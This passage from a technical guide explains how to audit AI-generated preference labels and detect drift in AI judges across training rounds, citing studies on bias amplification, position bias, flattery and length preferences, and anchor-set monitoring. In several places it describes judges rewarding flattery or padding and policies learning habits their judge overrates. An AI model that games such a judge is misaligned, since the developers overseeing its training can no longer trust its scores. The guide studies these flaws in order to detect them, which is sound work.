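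Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether social bias grows at the same time. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated this for five rounds. In half of the runs, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other half, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

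To measure bias, the researchers had each model read a real biography and choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they took the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's. They then squared these differences and averaged them. A higher average means the model treated men and women less equally. They also gave each model MMLU, a general knowledge test on which a model that guesses would score about 25 per cent.

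| Training and writing method | Gap before | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued from the last model, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued from the last model, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted each round, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted each round, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

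The MMLU score was 42.1 per cent before the first round. In that round it fell by less than two points in three of the four runs and stayed level in the other, while the gap grew in all four. This supports the researchers' main claim that bias can grow before a model's general ability clearly declines. An owner who monitored only general ability could have missed the growth in bias.

The later rounds are less consistent. In the second row, the gap returned almost to where it began, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing and it had become worse at identifying professions. It may have treated men and women more equally only because it was identifying professions badly for both. The researchers conclude that restarting weakens the effect. This holds with real openings, but with the three examples the restarted run ended with the larger gap.

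Proskurina and colleagues also point out that the models kept getting better at predicting text while the bias grew. This is weak evidence that the models were improving at anything, because the researchers measured prediction on each round's own training text, most of which became more machine-like and so probably easier to predict.

#### Replacing data or adding to it

In these runs, each round's biographies replaced the previous round's. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping enough human text in the data prevented or weakened collapse. If a developer keeps the original human text and adds an equal amount of synthetic text each round, human text still makes up a sixth of the collection after five rounds, whereas none remains if each batch replaces the last.

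A little human text may not be enough, though. The gap grew even when the biographies began with real openings, which left nearly half of each one human-written on average.

*Meta-Rewarding* and CREAM also replaced their preference data each round, training only on newly labelled pairs and using human examples only at the start. Each round of *Meta-Rewarding* also continued from the previous model, much as in the earlier calculation where resetting the reference let a constant leaning grow. These experiments therefore can't show whether keeping human labels in the training data throughout would have held the judge's scores steady.

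### Changes between commercial versions

Developers of commercial models seldom publish enough about their training for anyone to trace a change in values to its cause, but outsiders can still compare one version with the next. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 27 models from six families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek.

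The researchers wrote ten scenarios, each of which sets two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user who has had a bad day at work wants help with a resignation letter. The model can write it as asked, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through savings and job prospects, which the researchers count as helpfulness. They gave each model every scenario in 21 wordings, with the two options in both orders, and counted a choice only if it stayed the same when the order changed.

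The weight on autonomy fell from the oldest version to the newest in five of the six families. If version order made no difference, a trend in values this strong would appear about 1.3 per cent of the time. The fall was concentrated in two low-stakes scenarios, the resignation letter and a request for satire, where the average share of choices for autonomy across the families fell from about 33 to 11 per cent. American adults chose autonomy in 54 per cent of their answers to the same scenarios, so the newer models were further from the human answers than the older ones.

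The models also became more consistent. The share of choices that stayed the same when the order of the options changed rose from 78 to 84 per cent, and it rose in every model family. As with CREAM's successive judges, greater consistency did not mean closer agreement with people.

Mitic and colleagues say they can't identify the cause. The developers may have changed their written policies, their human labels, their training data or all three, and competing companies face similar public pressure. Self-labelling is another possible cause, but the pattern gives it little support. Anthropic and DeepSeek have both described using their models' own judgments in training, yet in the low-stakes scenarios Claude's choices for autonomy went from 11 of 33 to 11 of 39, while DeepSeek's went from 18 of 27 to 1 of 35.

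## How to audit a batch of AI-written preference labels

A developer can examine the labels before training on them, whereas people outside the company can only compare its finished models. The steps below audit a single batch, such as 10,000 pairs from one round of self-labelling. The early steps need only more AI verdicts, and the later ones need people.

AI judges cost far less than human annotators. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 AI judges for known biases. The five language models from 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts, so relabelling a whole batch of 10,000 verdicts would cost between $3 and $73. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators in seven languages. The annotators spent 12 minutes on each pair and earned about $25 an hour, so each pair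 cost about $5. They judged five criteria and wrote a reason for each, so a single choice would cost less, but people can still check only a small part of most batches.

### Record what produced each label

For every label, the developer should store the judge's exact version, the full prompt, the principle, the order of the answers and the model that wrote each one. These records reveal few faults on their own, but the later steps depend on them. For example, nobody can discover that a fault occurs under only one principle unless the program saved which principle it drew.

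Even small changes to the judging prompt can change which judge ranks first. Mikhailov and colleagues ranked judges under three versions of their prompt, separately for each of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three versions in only four of the 35 combinations.

The developer should also keep the judge's raw output, because the program that reads it can make mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, only 77 per cent of outputs followed the requested format exactly, and the researchers needed a more forgiving program to recover 90.5 per cent of the expected verdicts.

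In UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-labelled answers, GPT-4 critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score. In 2023 the data-labelling company Argilla sorted the answers by score and noticed that some with the top mark of 10 had very negative critiques. It found hundreds of these cases. Without the critiques, their scores would have looked like ordinary high marks. Argilla then built new preference pairs from GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness.

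### Swap the answers and repeat the label

Next, the judge labels each pair again with the answers in the opposite order. A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. These are some of Mikhailov and colleagues' results:

| Judge | Chose the first position in both orders | Chose the second position in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
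|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

Qwen3-32B had almost no average preference for either position, yet it changed nearly a third of its verdicts when the responses were swapped. In most of those cases, it called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. An auditor who measured only the average preference would have called this judge unbiased and missed its instability.

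Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway, because a judge can answer the same prompt differently twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt a second time and calculated

excess = share of verdicts that the swap changes − share that a plain repetition changes

Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again in the same order. If swapping the order changed 12 per cent of them, the excess would be 3 points. By this measure, position bias has become small in recent language models. The excess was at most 6 points for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 points for the two from 2024.

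Position bias was larger for typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 points, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Anthropic's 2022 pipeline read its soft labels from the probabilities of two letters in much the same way, so a developer who copies that design can't assume that using a recent model removes the bias.

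With soft labels, the auditor should compare the probabilities as well as the winners. A judge might give an answer a probability of 0.90 when it appears first and 0.60 when it appears second. The answer wins both times, but the two labels correspond to very different reward gaps. Averaging them gives 0.75, with each answer shown once in each position.

The swap test detects only preferences that depend on the order of the answers, so a judge that always chose the more flattering answer would pass.

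### Look for cycles

If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its verdicts are inconsistent, and at least one must be wrong if the answers have a true order of quality. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues had judges compare every pair in sets of four answers and counted the sets that contained such a cycle. Leading models produced cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of sets, including 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the six comparisons would produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of sets.

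Checking the verdicts for cycles needs no human labels, but it finds only some of the errors. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. If the judge wrongly ranks B above A but gets the other two pairs right, its verdicts give the consistent but wrong order B, A, C. If each verdict has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, at least one of the three is wrong 27 per cent of the time, but they form a cycle only 9 per cent of the time.

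Liu and colleagues attribute cycles mainly to random error, using a model in which each verdict has an independent chance of being wrong. Two other causes can produce them in a constitutional pipeline. A judge that always picks the first answer will create a cycle if the program shows it A then B, B then C, and C then A. A program that draws a new principle for each comparison can also create one without any error, because A may be safer than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. To avoid both, the auditor should use only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and use the same principle for every comparison in a set.

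A judge can also have a low cycle rate because it declares many ties. One of Liu and colleagues' prompts for Qwen3-32B reduced the rate from 6.7 to 2.3 per cent, but accuracy also fell, from 85.7 to 76.8 per cent. They explain that cautious prompts produce more ties and so leave fewer verdicts that could form a cycle. The auditor should therefore report the share of ties next to the cycle rate.

Checking for preference cycles can't detect a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers by length, so its labels never form a cycle. The check also needs at least three answers per prompt, and many pipelines save only two, so the auditor has to generate one or two more for a sample of prompts.

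### Have people label a blinded sample

The first three steps compare the judge with itself, so only human reviewers can reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. The reviewers should not see the AI label, the judge's reasons or the names of the models that wrote the answers.

The judge's explanations are especially likely to mislead. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people judges' explanations without the answers and asked which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanation supported it 87 per cent of the time and supported the right verdict only 2 per cent. A clear argument for a label is therefore little evidence that the label is right.

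The order of the answers should be random for human annotators too. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators preferred answer A in 58 to 64 per cent of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. The better models' answers may have come first more often, but a random order would have ruled out that explanation.

Human annotators also need to be able to mark a pair as a tie. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators rated 95 per cent of the pairs as ties on safety. Three of the judges almost always picked a winner on the safety of Yoruba answers, and matched the annotators only 6 per cent of the time. The auditor should report results for tied pairs separately, because a forced choice on those pairs mostly reflects the judge's own preference.

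A panel of AI judges is a poor substitute for people. When one of the five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* was wrong about a comparison, another was also wrong 69 per cent of the time. On 8.9 per cent of all comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the annotators had rejected.

#### Why a random sample can miss a whole category

Suppose that 12 of 750 labels share a fault, as when a judge's rejections taught a model to stop naming the capitals of former states. The chance that a random sample of 50 labels contains none of the 12 is

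(ways to choose 50 of the 738 sound labels) / (ways to choose 50 of all 750) ≈ 0.43

So the audit would miss the fault entirely about 43 per cent of the time. A sample of about 165 would reduce that to 5 per cent, but the auditor would still expect to see only two or three of the faulty labels among the ordinary errors. The fault also lowers overall agreement by just 1.6 percentage points, too little to notice.

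Stratified sampling works much better. The auditor sorts the prompts into groups, such as medical questions, requests for code and questions about capitals, and draws a minimum number from each. If the 12 faulty labels are in a group of 17, a random sample of five from that group has a 1 in 6,188 chance of missing all of them. Checking five pairs from each of 40 groups would mean checking 200 pairs, which would cost about $1,000 at *PRIMEAPE*'s rates.

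Five labels can reveal a serious fault but give only a rough error rate, so the auditor should label more from any group that looks bad. To estimate agreement for the whole batch, each group has to count according to its real size:

overall agreement = Σ (group's share of the batch × agreement in that group)

Suppose that medical questions make up 10 per cent of a batch, and the judge agrees with people on 60 per cent of them and 88 per cent of everything else. Overall agreement is then 85.2 per cent. An auditor who sampled both groups equally and forgot to weight the results by each group's share of the batch would report 74 per cent.

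It also makes sense to oversample the labels the judge was least confident about. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant change to the prompt reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that decision models gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. Some confident labels still belong in the sample, because an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer reversed those too.

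Stratified sampling depends on having the right groups. If the auditor groups former states with general geography, the fault is nearly as hard to find as it would be without stratification.

#### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The human sample can also correct figures for the whole batch. Suppose the judge prefers the more cautious answer in 60 per cent of pairs, and the developer wants to know how often people would. The human sample provides two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the cautious answer when people do, here 0.85. Specificity is the share on which it picks the other answer when people do, here 0.75. If the true rate is p, the judge's rate will be

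observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

which gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 58%

The judge picks the more cautious response only slightly more often than people do, because its errors in one direction nearly cancel its errors in the other. But it still disagrees with people on 19 per cent of the pairs, and using those labels trains the model towards the wrong response in those pairs.

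The formula assumes that the human labels are right, that the sample represents the batch, and that the judge's error rates depend only on which answer people would choose. The last assumption often fails, so the auditor should estimate the error rates separately for important groups of questions. For example, if specificity is 0.60 on medical questions and the observed rate there is also 60 per cent, the corrected rate is 44 per cent. The sum of sensitivity and specificity must also be well above 1, or the judge's verdicts carry almost no information.

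The corrected figure is also less precise than it looks. If the auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from 100 human-labelled pairs each, the 95 per cent interval around 58 per cent runs from about 49 to 67 even with 10,000 AI labels in the batch, and adding more AI labels would hardly narrow it.

### Change one feature at a time

Disagreement between the AI judge's labels and people's shows that something is wrong, but not what the judge is responding to. For example, long answers are often also more complete, so a preference for them could be reasonable. The auditor can separate length from completeness by making pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

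*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect a judge's preferences. To test jargon, a language model rewrites an answer to add technical terms, then rewrites the result to remove them. The judge compares the two rewrites. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would be less fair, because rewriting can also change the tone or correct mistakes. For each feature, three people also judge each of 100 pairs, and the majority decides the human preference.

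The features' average correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. That comparison leaves out the more worrying fact that the reward model tended to favour features that people mildly disliked. The researchers also tested three language models as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about half for people.

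A strong preference isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models preferred list-formatted answers 89.5 per cent of the time, but people mostly liked them too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. Models and people with similar overall rates can still disagree on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6 per cent of the pairs. An audit therefore needs human verdicts on the same rewritten pairs, not just a human average from somewhere else.

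One hundred pairs are enough to detect a bias this large, but detecting a 55 per cent leaning takes closer to a thousand.

#### Length and padding

In *PRIMEAPE*, when annotators called a pair a tie and the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish. If neither length nor anything that goes with it made a difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent. On overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long, but no more often when the lengths were similar.

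Yet Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language models penalized answers for padding. Most of *PRIMEAPE*'s judges were older, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also tested different kinds of length. *PRIMEAPE* compared natural answers, where a longer one may contain more information, while Lukassen and colleagues added words that contributed nothing useful. A judge could favor longer natural answers and still penalize padding, so an auditor should test both.

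#### Where to put the feature

Lukassen and colleagues also show why an auditor must add the feature to each answer in turn. They added made-up citations, which most of the decision models disliked. When the citation was on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent, so an auditor who stopped there would have reported an improvement. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent when the citation was on the better answer, because the model was reacting to the citation in both cases.

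A neutral version of the change makes a useful control. When researchers added a note saying that an answer came from a woman or a refugee, decision models acting as judges changed some verdicts, but no more than when the note said "software engineer", so the effect came from adding a note rather than from the identity in it.

For soft labels, the auditor should check the probabilities as well as the winners. Fake citations, claims about what most people preferred, changes of tone and swapped positions each moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 per cent of prompts without changing the winner. An auditor who counts only winners would miss these shifts, which still change the reward.

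A rewrite never changes only the intended feature. For example, a rewrite in an angry tone may also be less clear, in which case the judge is right to mark it down. The method also tests only the features someone thought to include.

### Put into words what the labels reward

Two methods start from the labels and search for an explanation, so they can suggest a bias that nobody had in mind.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) derives a list of principles from preference labels, the reverse of the usual process. A language model reads labelled pairs and proposes general rules that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the answer that recommends seeing a doctor". The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs and records whether the rule favours the chosen answer, the rejected one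 or neither. The rules that best match the labels become the recovered constitution. Finally, a model labels pairs using only those rules, and the researchers measure how many of the original labels it reproduces.

For a constitutional pipeline, the auditor can compare the rules recovered from the labels with those in the constitution. If "prefer the longer answer" explains many labels but isn't in the constitution, the judge has probably added it. Rare rules need separate attention because a ranking by total matches can put them near the bottom even when they decide almost every pair they apply to. For example, if the rule about doctors applies to 40 of 1,000 pairs and matches 38 of those labels, it explains less than 4 per cent of the batch.

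WIMHF, short for *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), begins with numbers instead of proposed rules. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a larger set. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and gives the feature a name, such as "refuses the request". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning:

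log-odds that (A) wins = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

Here z is the strength of a feature in the difference between (A) and (B), and b is how much the labels reward that feature. The auditor can add length as another term to help separate a preference for refusals from a preference for short answers.

WIMHF can also show how the paired answers in the batch differ. For example, it could show that both answers to a political question nearly always take the same side, as they did in the preference data that Bhatia and colleagues studied.

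Both methods find associations, not causes. A feature named "gives medical detail" might track length or confidence instead, and the model that names it may share the judge's blind spots. The auditor should treat each result as a hypothesis and test it with new pairs that differ in that feature.

### Can human labels serve as the standard?

Most of these steps treat people's judgments as correct, but people are inconsistent too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at cases where one person rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9 per cent of cases in one dataset and 35.7 per cent in another. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

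The 35.7 per cent figure overstates the problem, because it includes pairs of prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently. On the pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the scores differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot. Both figures come from only a few prompts. They are also based on scores, and a person who scores inconsistently might still choose reliably between two answers side by side.

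Inconsistent raters can change conclusions as well as add noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Nobody has shown that these raters are right, so dropping the others would change the standard without necessarily improving it.

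An auditor can measure the problem by giving each person some of the same pairs again a week or two later. Suppose people repeat their own choice 85 per cent of the time. If their slips are independent, each label has about an 8 per cent chance of being a slip, since

0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85

If 8 per cent of the human labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would agree with only 92 per cent of them, and a judge that agrees with 80 per cent is probably right about 86 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three people's labels would reduce the human error rate to about 2 per cent.

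Checking whether annotators repeat their own choices doesn't reveal when they read the question differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both will choose consistently. The auditor can only find such differences by asking annotators for their reasons or by comparing groups of annotators. If annotators remain evenly split on some kind of prompt, there is no single human standard for the AI labels to match, and an agreement score for those prompts means little.

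### Does a cleaner batch train a better model?

Labels that score well in an audit can still produce a poor model. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) compared five ways of choosing 64 machine-written training examples for classifying news and short messages in four African languages. An AI judge rated 90.4 per cent of the labels correct for the most accurate method, but the classifier trained on those examples scored 0.163 out of 1. Another method had 89.0 per cent correct and led to a score of 0.202. Taking the first 64 examples without checks gave 76.7 per cent correct labels and a score of 0.167.

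For each of the eight combinations of task and language, the researchers ranked the five methods by label accuracy and by final score. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04. But in three of the combinations, nearly all the methods led to the same poor classifier, and excluding those three raised the average correlation to 0.50.

Ha Xuan and colleagues' study is weak evidence about preference labels. They studied classification, used a single random seed, and relied on an AI judge to decide which labels were correct. The differences between most methods could easily be due to chance. Their general point is still plausible, because the value of a training set also depends on its variety. An auditor who deletes every doubtful pair may be left with easy comparisons from which the model learns nothing new.

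Before a full training run, auditors can train one small model on the audited batch and another on a copy in which people have corrected the faults. Testing both models on each kind of prompt separately would show whether the faults in the labels affect the model's behavior, and whether correcting them makes it worse on other kinds of prompts.

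## How to detect drift between rounds and choose a remedy

An audit of one batch can show that a judge agrees with people on 76 per cent of pairs, but not whether agreement was higher a month ago. To track agreement over time, a developer needs an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of answer pairs with trusted human labels. The current judge labels these pairs again in every round. Because the answers and human labels stay the same, a shift in agreement that is too large to be chance must come from the judge or its prompt.

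### Building an anchor set

The developer should draw the anchors before the first round, from the same mix of prompts that the pipeline uses, with a minimum number for each important topic and principle. The set should include close calls, because a small change in the judge's preferences will flip those first. Three people label each pair without seeing the AI's verdict, and the majority label becomes the standard. At *PRIMEAPE*'s rate of about $5 per pair, three labels on each of 500 pairs would cost about $7,500. Relabelling the pairs in both orders with one of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues priced would cost at most about $7 a round.

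The anchors, both questions and answers, must stay out of the policy's training data, the judge's training data and the worked examples in the judge's prompt. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that trained judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. If the policy is also the judge, training on an anchor's prompt could therefore raise agreement on that anchor without improving the judge in general. Choosing between candidate judges by their anchor scores causes a milder form of the same problem, so it helps to keep a second set of anchors for occasional use.

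Subtle changes take hundreds of anchors to detect. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced a Gemini judge with another version that scored answers up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors, and one anchor rescored for every five ordinary items, the monitor detected the replacement in all 60 simulated runs. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 items, it detected the replacement in four. On a second dataset, the monitor detected the replacement in 50 of 60 runs with 200 anchors and the more frequent rescoring.

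Anchor sets also go out of date, because people's idea of a good answer can change. Li recommends relabelling them periodically against the current standard. When the developer replaces some of the pairs, the same judge should label the old and new versions of the set in the same round. Otherwise, a jump caused by easier pairs could be mistaken for an improvement in the judge.

Old pairs can't reveal how the judge handles the newest policy's answers, so each round also needs a small fresh sample with human labels. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe such a check at Netflix, where a judge screens short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Each week at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new titles. On every measure, the judge had to score at least

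average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation between raters

with the raters' majority as the standard for everyone. If three raters match the majority on 95, 90 and 85 per cent of items, the judge needs 80 per cent. If they match it on 95, 85 and 75 per cent, the judge needs only 65. The lower bar is reasonable in a week of hard items, but careless raters lower it too.

The Netflix judge never fell below the threshold in five weeks, so the alarm and the retuning it triggers have not been tested in live use. The reviewers still found faults that did not show up in the agreement scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials from very different cultures.

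### Testing a six-point fall

Suppose that the first judge agrees with people on 410 of 500 anchors (82 per cent) and the next one on 380 (76 per cent). Comparing them pair by pair, the developer finds that 50 verdicts turned from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the judge hadn't really changed, each of those 70 verdicts would have been equally likely to move either way. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, is

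z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero about once in 3,000 tests. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 9 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a z of only 2.3, because it ignores that both judges labelled the same pairs.

The test detects only a net change. If 50 verdicts had moved in each direction, z would be zero even though a fifth of the labels had changed. The developer should therefore compare the total number of changes with the number that occur when the old judge labels the anchors twice.

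A change limited to one topic can also be hidden in the total. Suppose 12 of 40 medical anchors turn wrong and none turn right, while among the other 460 anchors, 20 turn wrong and 20 turn right. Then z is 3.5 for the medical anchors alone but 1.7 for the whole set. Testing each topic separately produces more false alarms, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

#### Looking again every round

Repeated testing has the same problem. A common kind of monitoring runs a test at the 5 per cent level after every new observation. When Li applied it to data in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the runs. A developer who plans ten rounds can divide the 5 per cent evenly among them, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to about 2.8, and the six-point fall still exceeds it.

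For continuous monitoring, Li uses a running product that works like a series of bets:

W = (1 + λ₁(q₀ − g₁)) × (1 + λ₂(q₀ − g₂)) × …

Here g is the judge's score for an anchor minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q₀ is the average of g before monitoring began. The bet λ depends only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that W ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the developer checks it. If the judge becomes harsher, g tends to fall below q₀ and W grows. A second product with the sign reversed detects leniency. Li ran ten of these products, one for each direction on five criteria, which limited the overall risk of a false alarm to 10 per cent. The monitor raised two false alarms in 60 runs.

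### Did the judge change, or the answers?

To find the cause of a fall in agreement, the developer has both judges label both sets of answers. The old set can be the anchors. For the new set, the new policy answers the same prompts, and people label those pairs as well. These illustrative figures show agreement with people:

| | Old policy's answers | New policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 82% | 79% |
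| New judge | 76% | 72% |

Changing the judge lowers the score by 6 points on the old answers and 7 on the new ones. Changing the answers lowers it by 3 points with the old judge and 4 with the new. Most of the ten-point fall therefore comes from the judge. The 3-point drop could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 2.5 points with 500 pairs in each set.

If the old judge had scored 82 per cent on the old policy's answers and 72 on the new policy's, and the new judge 81 and 71, the change in answers would explain the drop. A more worrying result would be 82 and 80 for the old judge but 81 and 68 for the new one. Changing only the judge or only the policy barely lowers the score, but the new judge does much worse on the new policy's answers. The policy has probably learned something that its current judge overrates, as one would expect if self-judging reinforced the model's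 habits.

The same people should label the old and new pairs at the same time, in random order, because human standards may have changed since the first round. They should also label some pairs independently. If they agree on 90 per cent of the old pairs but only 80 per cent of the new ones, the new pairs are harder to label, and the judge may not have become worse.

Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison with judges trained on answers from older or newer models. The older models solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of maths problems and the newer ones 42 to 50 per cent. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. Every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones. This can't be fully explained by the newer pairs being harder to judge, because judges trained on the newer answers did better on those than on the older ones.

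Too few anchors can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Li made a judge artificially harsher while a separate monitor tracked the quality of the product the judge was scoring. With 50 anchors, the product was wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores set off the product-quality alarm before enough anchors had been rescored. This never happened with 200 anchors, rescored four times as often.

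### Freezing or updating the judge

If the judge changed for the worse, the simplest remedy is to go back to the previous version and relabel the affected batches. This requires saved weights and prompts. Saving only the model's name isn't enough, because a provider can change which model the name refers to.

*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on chemistry, keeps its judge frozen for the whole run. It argues that an updated judge would give the policy a moving target and make it harder to tell why the policy improved. This reasoning is sensible, but it isn't based on a comparison with an updated judge.

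A frozen judge can't drift on old answers, but it keeps its original errors and may fail on new kinds of answer. Singh and colleagues found that training the judge on newer answers consistently improved its accuracy on them. They also found that continuing to train an older judge balanced accuracy on old and new answers better than training on either alone.

*J-Zero* (2026), which trains a question writer, a policy and a judge together, also supports updating the judge. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent. Accuracy rose 3.70 points on chat but only 0.10 on safety, where it was already near the maximum. A fixed benchmark works much like an anchor set, so this is good evidence that a judge can change without getting worse on old pairs. The benchmark can't show whether the judge stayed accurate on its own policy's new answers.

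The developer can therefore keep the judge frozen within a round and update it between rounds only if the new version passes tests on both the anchors and fresh pairs. Kong and colleagues add a manual review before any update and keep the old instructions in case they need to restore them.

### Adding outside information

When the answers have changed, the most direct remedy is to label some of the new ones by hand and retrain the judge on them. Human raters' reasons can be as useful as their labels. At Netflix, a language model rewrote the judge's instructions after being given examples of the judge disagreeing with people. In one version, the examples were only wrong verdicts, while another also included cases where the judge and the human rater had rejected a text for different reasons. On one of three criteria, the first version brought essentially no improvement over eight repetitions,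 while the second made the judge better at catching bad explanations. On another criterion, the second version also caused the judge to reject more good texts. The starting set had only about 900 human-labelled examples.

Moonshot uses tasks with checkable answers to update Kimi K2's judge. These tasks are cheaper than human labels, but they don't directly correct a judge's new preference for disclaimers.

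Soft labels, clamping and CREAM's discount add no outside information, so they suit a judge whose errors are mostly overconfident judgments on near-ties, but not a judge with a consistent bias.

A judge from another model family is an option when the policy and its judge have drifted together. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), an outside reward model produced a better policy than two ordinary forms of self-rewarding, but a version that trained the model's internal judgments to agree with each other did better still. A stronger outside judge also has its own biases, such as the preference for long answers that may have skewed the outside judge's verdicts in *Meta-Rewarding*. It has to pass the same anchors before it replaces the current judge.

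### Using several judges

Pooling judges may reduce dependence on any one of them, but the resulting policy can score lower than one trained with the better judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. Policies trained with five judges, each using the same marking criteria, scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek produced a policy that scored 0.307, while policies trained with those judges separately scored 0.296 and 0.338.

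Two changes did better than a plain average. One replaces an answer's reward with the average for its group when the judges' ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, so training neither encourages nor discourages that answer. At a threshold of 30 per cent (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), this affected about 5 per cent of answers and raised the Gemini and DeepSeek result to 0.347.

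The other change gives more weight to a confident judge:

weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the judge's rating)

Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, so its weight is 1, and another is split evenly between 1 and 5, so its average is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighting alone gave 0.330, and adding the disagreement filter gave 0.364, the best result.

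These gains are less certain than they look. On a smaller version of the test, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no filter, 0.273 when the filter removed 2 per cent of answers and 0.330 when it removed 5 per cent. There is no obvious reason why removing 2 per cent of answers would lower the score that much, so some of the variation may be chance differences between training runs. On science questions, where Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4o-mini also graded the medical test, although the combination still ranked first when a model from another family regraded it.

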